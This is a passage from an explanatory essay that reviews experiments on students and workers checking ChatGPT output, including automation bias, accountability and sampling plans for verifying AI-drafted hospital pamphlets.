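The lesson was a game of 12 two-choice questions, with worked examples and feedback. It taught students to set out a chain of causes and effects, explain why each link should hold, and say when it would fail. The other students answered the same questions without instruction or feedback. Everyone then wrote up to 180 words of advice on how the university's shop could get more alumni to notice and buy its merchandise. The ChatGPT groups could use GPT-4o.

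Three trained master's students marked each answer from 1 to 5. The researchers also measured the reasoning in each answer, the number and variety of its ideas, and its similarity to the advice of three experts. In the table, SD means standard deviations, and the last column gives any effect beyond the sum of the two separate effects.

| Outcome | Reasoning lesson | ChatGPT | Extra effect of both |
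|---|---|---|---|
| Mark out of 5 | Slightly negative | +0.86 points | None detectable |
| Explaining why an idea would work | +0.55 SD | None alone | Positive |
| Saying when it would fail | +0.85 SD | None alone | About +0.20 SD |
| Coherent chain of cause and effect | +0.15 SD | +0.45 SD | +0.48 SD |
| Number of ideas | Small increase | More than +0.5 SD | Small increase |
| Variety of ideas within an answer | About +0.5 SD | Small increase | Close to zero |
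| Difference from other students' ideas | Increase | None detectable | None detectable |

ChatGPT raised marks from about 2.1 to about 3.0 and brought answers closer to the experts' advice. The lesson changed how students argued but did not raise their marks. Markers tended to give lower marks to answers that explained mechanisms or said when an idea would fail, and to ideas unlike other students'. A teacher who wants students to question AI output should therefore make sure the marking scheme rewards this. The Florida scheme, for example, listed deductions for unnoticed problems with references but none for missed content errors.

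Students who had both the lesson and ChatGPT explained their reasoning most fully. Asirvatham and colleagues conclude that people keep using a skill they have learned even when a capable tool is available. But the researchers had told the trained students to apply the lesson, and the students did so in the same session. The experiment therefore shows that people can follow a recent instruction while using ChatGPT, but not whether they would apply the lesson unprompted a month later.

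The sample is also less informative than its size suggests, because the researchers randomised 13 whole classes rather than individual students. Classmates share a teacher and a room, and may resemble one another in other ways. If 5% of the variation in marks lies between classes, 1,053 students in classes of about 81 provide as much information as roughly 211 independent students. The effect of ChatGPT on marks is large enough to be credible even so, but the smaller effects are less certain.

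Asirvatham and colleagues attribute about half of ChatGPT's effect on marks to better content. They get this figure by adjusting for measured features such as coherence, number of ideas and sentence length, which reduces the effect from 0.86 to 0.36 points, or 42% of the original. The remainder could reflect better advice or polish that they did not measure.

The study did not measure whether students detected AI errors. The researchers planted no wrong answers and did not record which of ChatGPT's suggestions students accepted. They also chose a well-documented marketing problem on which they expected ChatGPT to do well. They say they can't tell whether students learned or retained anything from producing better answers.

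OpenAI has a commercial interest in the trial's result because it sells ChatGPT to universities. Two of the trial's authors work at OpenAI, a third did so during the study, and a fourth was a paid contractor. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) describes ChatGPT and training in critical thinking as "complementary". The researchers found no reliable evidence that either increased the other's effect on marks, the most direct measure of quality, although this was one of the main hypotheses in the trial's registration, *Causal Reasoning and AI-Assisted Decision Making* in the AEA RCT Registry. "Complementary" fits the results on the reasoning measures better. OpenAI also says that students still had to evaluate ChatGPT's responses, but the experiment did not measure whether or how well they did so.

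### What students remember later

Correcting a chatbot's essay is also meant to teach students the subject. In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui (2025) tested what students remember after using ChatGPT without being required to check its output. He randomly assigned 120 business students in Brazil to study topics in AI with either ChatGPT or ordinary sources such as textbooks and web searches, and gave them two weeks to prepare a ten-minute presentation. The ChatGPT group was briefly reminded to verify claims but could otherwise use the tool as they liked.

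About 45 days later, 85 of the students took a surprise test of 20 multiple-choice questions. Those who had used ChatGPT got 57.5% right and the others got 68.5%, a difference of 0.68 standard deviations. The ChatGPT users had also studied for less time, 3.2 hours compared with 5.8.

When Barcaui adjusted for study time, the gap between the two groups fell from 1.1 to 0.65 points out of 10. He gives a 95% interval of 0.19 to 1.11, but the standard errors he reports for the groups imply a wider one, from about 0 to 1.3. Most of the harm could therefore have come from students studying less. That would still be a drawback of using ChatGPT, but a teacher could address it by requiring more work, such as a thorough critique.

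Students took no test immediately after the presentations, so the results can't show that ChatGPT users forgot faster. Barcaui drew the forgetting curves by assuming that both groups started at 100%. The test also covered the full set of topics, although each student had prepared a presentation on only one, so some of the difference may reflect how widely students read or how well they listened to one another. Nobody monitored whether the comparison group avoided AI, and any AI use in that group could have made the gap look smaller than it was.

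A larger set of records gives some support for the concern. Entrepreneur's *Is ChatGPT Dulling Your Brain?* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of California, Irvine, examined ten years of data from a mathematics platform. In supervised exams without AI, students after ChatGPT's release were 25% less likely to solve word problems than similar students before it. Their results on graphing problems, which are hard to paste into a chatbot, did not change. A general decline in mathematics is therefore a less likely explanation, though other changes in teaching or homework could have affected word problems alone.

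A trial to test whether a critique assignment protects learning would need three groups: no AI, free use of ChatGPT, and ChatGPT with compulsory checking of its output. To detect an effect half as large as Barcaui's, each group would need about 136 students at the final test. If students dropped out at the same rate as in his study, each group would have to start with about 190.

### More demanding interfaces

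Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, tried building some of this work into the chatbot. They randomly assigned 85 people, mostly students, to one of four versions:

- a standard chatbot that gave complete answers
- one that asked people to explain its answer in their own words and commented on their explanation
- one that offered counterarguments and questions about likely misconceptions
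- one that gave hints and held back the solution until people had tried

Participants used it to learn an academic concept and to solve a puzzle about weighing coins. After each task, they rated their understanding and answered a question, and a researcher marked their answer.

People with the standard chatbot had the lowest scores on both tasks, 1.90 out of 3 for the concept and 1.40 out of 4 for the puzzle. Hints raised the puzzle score by 45%, to about 2.0, and this was the only reliable improvement in learning after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. People with the other two versions also had higher average scores, but these differences could be due to chance.

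The results suggest that having to explain the chatbot's answer brought people's confidence closer to their performance. On the concept task, people with the standard chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 out of 5, and those who had to explain the answer rated theirs at 4.32. With ratings and marks converted to percentages of their ranges, the standard group rated its understanding at 91% and scored 63%, while the explaining group rated its understanding at 83% and scored 79%. The gap was 28 points in the standard group and 4 in the explaining group, more because the explaining group scored higher than because it was less confident.

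It is unclear whether self-rated understanding differed reliably between the groups, because where the paper should give the tests for these ratings, it gives figures almost identical to those for the marked answers. The abstract says that explaining the answer led to a higher workload, but the overall differences were not significant.

The demanding versions also gave shorter answers than the standard chatbot and offered summaries and quizzes, so the hints may not fully explain the better puzzle scores. Participants rarely used the buttons for extra hints or solutions, and those offered counterargument quizzes answered only about a third of them. Eleftheriou and colleagues tested people straight after each task, so the study gives no evidence about whether they retained the skill. They also didn't plant errors, so the study doesn't show whether people who understand a chatbot's explanation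 would notice if it were wrong.

### Faults that newer models may not show

Long and colleagues collected their essays in January 2024, when the free version of ChatGPT used GPT-3.5. By January 2026 it used GPT-5.2, and they concede that the faults they found "may no longer be relevant". Students who practise on errors that current models seldom make may become good at a task they no longer need.

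| Fault in the 2024 essays | What a student needs to find it |
|---|---|
| A reference that does not exist | A search for the title |
| A real paper on activity-based costing, which has the same initials | A look at what the paper is about |
| "High-value" with no definition | Knowledge of how the method works |
| A benefit that would apply to almost any good practice | A question about what this method adds |
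| No mention of items in the wrong class | A comparison with the course notes |

Invented references are probably the fault most closely tied to older models. They can be fairly easy to find, and even the student who changed only two sentences noticed one. Finding the other faults depends on knowing the subject or reading the source, and a fluent new model could still produce them. The worry is therefore justified for an assignment that mainly rewards spotting fake references, but weaker for one that makes students compare each claim with evidence.

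Students may also learn to expect too many errors. Suppose a student flags 60% of wrong sentences and 10% of right ones. If half the sentences in a practice essay are wrong, 86% of the student's flags will be correct. If only 2% are wrong, as might happen with a better model, 11% of the flags will be correct. A student who did well in class could then waste a lot of time on correct sentences, or decide that checking is pointless.

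No published trial seems to have compared practice on old errors with practice on newer ones. In the meantime, a teacher can replace the essay each year with one from a current model, ask a colleague to look for faults in a sample of that model's answers, and plant the same kinds of fault in the new essay. The set of essays should also include some with nothing wrong, so that students practise deciding that an answer is good enough to use.

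## Getting people to do the checking properly

A teacher can read every critique a class hands in, but a hospital nurse who types an objection into a required box may be the only person who ever sees it. She soon learns what she can type to get to the next screen, and the tool then takes up her time without getting the draft checked.

### How a required check becomes a formality

Suppose the nurse has used the locked button for two months. In the first week, she wrote that an hour seemed a long wait after a low reading. Now she writes "could be clearer" about most sentences and attaches the same guideline each time. On busy days, she pastes in an objection from a second chatbot. The software records every step as complete, but its records may also contain signs of trouble, such as the illustrative ones below.

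| Formality | Sign in the records | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stock objections | The same wording about unrelated claims | The drafts share a real fault |
| Sources attached unread | The document never opened, or opened for a few seconds | She knows the guideline well or has it on paper |
| Critiques written by another AI | A long, polished objection that arrives in one paste | She wrote it in another program |
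| Fading attention | Less time per claim, and more planted errors missed | Practice has made her faster (this explains the time, but not the misses) |

If the nurse starts spending less time on checking, it is hard to tell why without planted errors. If she still catches them, she has probably become more skilled, but if she starts to miss them, her attention has probably faded. Planted errors are also harder to get around than a timer, since she can leave a document open without reading it. The software must reveal and correct each planted error before the pamphlet goes to patients.

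An AI-written critique is hard to spot from the records because it may be specific, varied and even correct. A colleague can check by asking the user to explain the objection and point to the passage that supports it. No published trial seems to have measured how quickly people start filling in required objections with stock phrases, so a buyer should compare records from the first month with later ones.

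### What happens to "I don't know"

People who can't verify a claim should be able to say so, but a required field may accept only an objection or a source. Even when they have the option, people seldom admit ignorance once an AI has offered an answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro report five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person was asked six questions about details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers deliberately used a model that got nearly all the questions wrong.

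People could ask for the AI's answer in experiments 1a to 3, while in experiment 4 it appeared automatically. Some participants in the last three experiments earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

| Experiment | People | Payment | "I don't know": no AI | "I don't know": AI | Right: no AI | Right: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
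| 1a | 314 | No | 36% | 6% | n/a | n/a |
| 1b | 310 | No | 44% | 3% | n/a | n/a |
| 2 | 812 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | 843 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | 853 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In the unpaid groups of the last three experiments, people with AI got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for people without it. Those with AI answered more questions and still got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some right answers with wrong ones. The AI advice also made people more confident. In experiment 2, average confidence on a 100-point scale was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it in the unpaid groups, and 37.7 and 73.5 in the paid groups. According to the abstract, confidence "nearly doubled", but in the unpaid groups it rose to about two and a half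 times the level without AI.

Payment led people to consult the AI less often, 4.53 times out of six instead of 5.27 in experiment 3. It also made people with AI more accurate, though still less accurate than people without it. Based on the published averages, paid participants in that experiment would have lost about 36 cents each over the six questions with AI and about 3 cents without it, whereas they would have lost nothing by answering "I don't know" every time.

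These experiments don't show how people treat an AI that is usually right and so is often sensible to follow. The researchers also counted blank answers and random typing as "I don't know", so some of the people who seemed to admit ignorance may not have tried to answer. They planned to check how they had sorted the answers with two language models, but found both unreliable at the task. An employer who wants an AI to pick out perfunctory objections should therefore first compare its judgements with those of human markers.

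People working without AI said "I don't know" least often in experiment 2, the only one that asked for a confidence rating after each answer. Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that the rating encouraged guessing, and dropped it. Comparing separate experiments gives only weak evidence, but designers should test a confidence slider before adding one. They should also provide an "I couldn't verify this" button that sends the claim to someone who can.

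### Having to justify a decision

Few employers could pay staff for each correct judgement. More often they make staff accountable, which in this research means that people expect to have to explain themselves to someone. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the evidence on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect on it or makes it worse.

In an interview with Government Executive (2017), the psychologist Philip Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. He said accountability helps only when people know before they decide that they will have to answer for the decision, respect their audience but do not know its views, and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

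People who know what their audience thinks can simply agree with it. In *The social context of accountability*, 191 women rated an interviewer's performance. Those who expected to answer for their ratings and had heard that the supervisor's rating was negative gave less favourable ratings. Timing also matters. If a tool asks the nurse for her reasons only after she has accepted a sentence, she may look for reasons to defend her choice instead of reasons to doubt it.

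A hospital could tell nurses at the start that a respected colleague will discuss a few of their decisions with them, without revealing what the colleague thinks of the draft. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, points out that an audience with unknown views is unusual in real work, because people generally know their managers. The hospital could use a reviewer from another ward, whose views the nurses might not know.

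Accountability can also do harm. Hall (2015) lists studies that linked it to wasted resources, flawed performance evaluations and more age stereotyping. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) calls it "no panacea" for intelligence agencies and recommends introducing it through controlled field trials.

### Answering for the method or for the result

An employer can judge the nurse by how she checks a draft or by how many errors she misses. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews experiments on this choice, most of which favour judging people by their method. In these studies, people who had to answer for their method searched for information more thoroughly and gave better-calibrated probabilities. One explanation is that pressure for results raises stress without giving people guidance on how to do better, while a defensible method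 protects them from blame for bad luck.

Patil and colleagues doubt that the advantage of judging people on method rather than results carries over to real organisations. Participants in the experiments usually didn't know which methods the evaluators preferred, so they had to choose one that anybody might accept. Employers tend to write the procedure down, and following it then becomes the safest course even when it works badly. An objection box with a minimum word count could easily have this effect. The experiments may also have treated the two groups differently. People judged on method often had an interview about their thinking, which could have made them feel respected, while some of those judged on results got only a bonus.

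In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) describe a ten-month forecasting tournament in which they randomly assigned 1,850 volunteers to be scored on accuracy, on method or on both equally. The volunteers forecast events such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a given date.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast probabilities and what happened. If someone gives an event a 75% chance and it happens, the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. A perfect forecast scores 0, and 50% on each of two options scores 0.5. The table gives the score of each group's average forecast, and the middle column converts it to the probability a forecaster would have to give the correct one of two options to get the same score.

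| Scored on | Brier score | Equivalent probability | Stayed in the tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 63% | 85% |
| Both | 0.297 | 61% | 81% |
| Method | 0.330 | 59% | 80% |

Half of the method score came from other forecasters' ratings of people's written reasons. The other half came from records, including how many links people put in their justifications and how often they clicked on news stories. The researchers had chosen these records because they predicted accuracy in earlier years, and did not tell forecasters exactly which records counted. Even so, people scored on method made less accurate forecasts than people scored on results. An employer who rewards staff for opening sources could get even worse results, because staff would soon find out what the software was counting.

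Better feedback could explain some of the difference between the groups, because people scored on accuracy received their scores throughout the tournament, while those scored on method got theirs only at the end. Scoring people on method did lead them to write explanations that helped other forecasters more. A hospital might therefore ask for written reasons when a colleague will use them.

The evidence that accountability of any kind helped is weaker. A group with no accountability scored 0.411, compared with 0.282 for an accountable group on the same separate platform. But the first group also had no feedback or training, and the paper describes assignment as random in one place and not random in another.

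Judging nurses by results would require planting errors or checking a sample a second time, because most sentences in a pamphlet are never tested by events as forecasts eventually are.

### When giving reasons makes judgement worse

Whether justification helps may depend on the task. Patil and colleagues describe an experiment in which accountability for results made people worse at simple analytical tasks but better at tasks that required weighing many features together. Judging whether a whole pamphlet would frighten a newly diagnosed patient is less analytical than comparing a waiting time with a guideline, and making the nurse justify each sentence might distract her from that judgement.

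In another experiment, people who had to justify their procedures became prone to the decoy effect, in which an unattractive option makes a similar but better one more appealing. Suppose the nurse is choosing between a short draft and a thorough one, and the chatbot adds a third that is as long as the thorough draft but covers less. The nurse can now easily argue for the thorough draft, although it is no better than before and patients may still need the short one.

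The review cites one experiment for each of these effects, so they are a better reason to test required justifications than to abandon them. What people have to justify also matters. In the laboratory studies, people who had to justify their method were less likely to keep investing in a failing plan, whereas having to justify results could make people more committed to it. Chang and colleagues reply that most of the warnings about making people justify results come from single-session studies, which give people little chance to learn from their mistakes. Their tournament gave people that chance but did not test whether having to give reasons makes people hold on to an AI's wrong answer.

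### Accountability and automated aids

Research on automated aids comes closer to that question. It began with studies of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an aid's output instead of looking at the evidence. In *Automation*, Skitka reports an experiment for NASA in which 80 students did a simulated flying task that required them to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended actions. These students knew the aid made mistakes and the gauges were always right.

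The aid gave no warning on six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students who had never had an aid. On another six events, the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted. Students followed it 3.92 times on average, and all but one followed it at least once. The aid still improved performance overall, from about 84 correct responses to 89, so removing it would have done more harm than good.

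The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that 82% of its recommendations were right when 94% were, yet they still followed about two-thirds of the wrong ones. Warning people that AI makes mistakes may therefore change what they believe about it without getting them to look at the evidence.

Later experiments added accountability, with mixed results:

- Wilkins describes an experiment from 2000 by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which accountable people missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong recommendations.
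- Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested professional pilots and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel that way.
- In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors, except among accountable students. With about 13 people per group, this needs replication.

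Professional pilots already answer for their flights, which may be why the researchers' demands added little. The same could be true of nurses. Wilkins also notes that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last. A hospital would need them to last for years, but most of the experiments lasted one session.

### What people will put up with

People can avoid a demanding tool. In *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, published in Communications of the ACM, the psychologist Giuseppe Riva says that users of consumer products "typically abandon systems that impose cognitive demands", even when the demands improve their decisions. He thinks professionals in medicine or law may be more willing to accept them. These claims are his expert opinion rather than measured results.

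In the forecasting tournament, about 85% of the people scored on accuracy stayed, compared with 80% of those scored on method. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p of about 0.01, treating each person as independent), but it is small, and the participants were volunteers interested in forecasting. Most of Tian and colleagues' house-price judges also disliked the demanding version, but they could not switch.

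A nurse who dislikes the locked button may write her pamphlets with a chatbot on her phone instead. The tool's records would then cover only the work she still puts through it, which could make her checking look better than it is. One sign of this is that fewer drafts pass through the tool while the ward produces as many pamphlets as before.

One way to reduce the burden on users is to interrupt them only when they need it. Communications of the ACM describes a system from the Harvard group behind the meal experiment that asks a few questions to estimate how heavily someone relies on the AI, then intervenes more with those who rely on it most. This could also direct help towards people who dislike effortful thinking, since they seemed to gain less from forcing. But users who learn what the questions are for may change their answers to avoid the interruptions.

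### Choosing what to check

An employer can also save time by requiring fewer checks. In this invented example, a hospital's AI drafts 200 claims a week, 10 of which are wrong. Forty of the claims are high-stakes, such as those about doses and waiting times, and 4 of those are wrong. A nurse has four hours a week to check the claims. A careful check takes 4 minutes and catches 80% of errors. If she checks every claim, she has 1.2 minutes for each, and a check that short catches 30%.

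| Plan | Time per week | High-stakes errors caught (of 4) | Other errors caught (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything carefully | 13 h 20 min | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Check everything in four hours | 4 h | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Check only the high-stakes claims | 2 h 40 min | 3.2 | 0 |
| Check a random 20 of the 200 | 1 h 20 min | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Check the high-stakes claims and a random 20 of the rest | 4 h | 3.2 | 0.6 |

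With four hours available, the last plan is the best. It catches nearly three times as many high-stakes errors as a hurried check of everything. If hurried checks caught more than 38% of errors, checking everything would catch more errors in total, but it would still miss more high-stakes errors than the last plan. The table doesn't count right answers that the nurse rejects by mistake, and the break-even formula would have to include them.

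Checking claims according to their stakes depends on sorting them correctly. For example, the one-hour wait might appear under "Tips for travellers", where nobody expects a medical instruction. A fixed rule, such as checking every number and every treatment instruction, is safer than asking a busy nurse which claims seem important.

The random sample catches few errors but shows whether the sorting works and whether the AI is getting worse. After ten weeks, the nurse will have checked 200 of the lower-stakes claims. If she has found 6 errors, the share of these claims with an error she would notice is probably between 1% and 6%. If the share rises after the supplier updates the model, the hospital can move more types of claim into the group she always checks.

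A colleague can sample the nurse's checks in the same way. Rechecking 6 of her 60 checks each week would take about 24 minutes. If she had rushed through 12 of the 60, the colleague would have a 75% chance of picking at least one of them. The review can encourage care, and not just catch lapses, only if she knows about it before she starts.

The hospital could also plant two errors a week among the claims a nurse checks. If she caught 14 of the 20 planted over ten weeks, her true detection rate would probably be between 46% and 88%. That estimate could reveal a large drop in attention but is too imprecise to rank nurses against each other.
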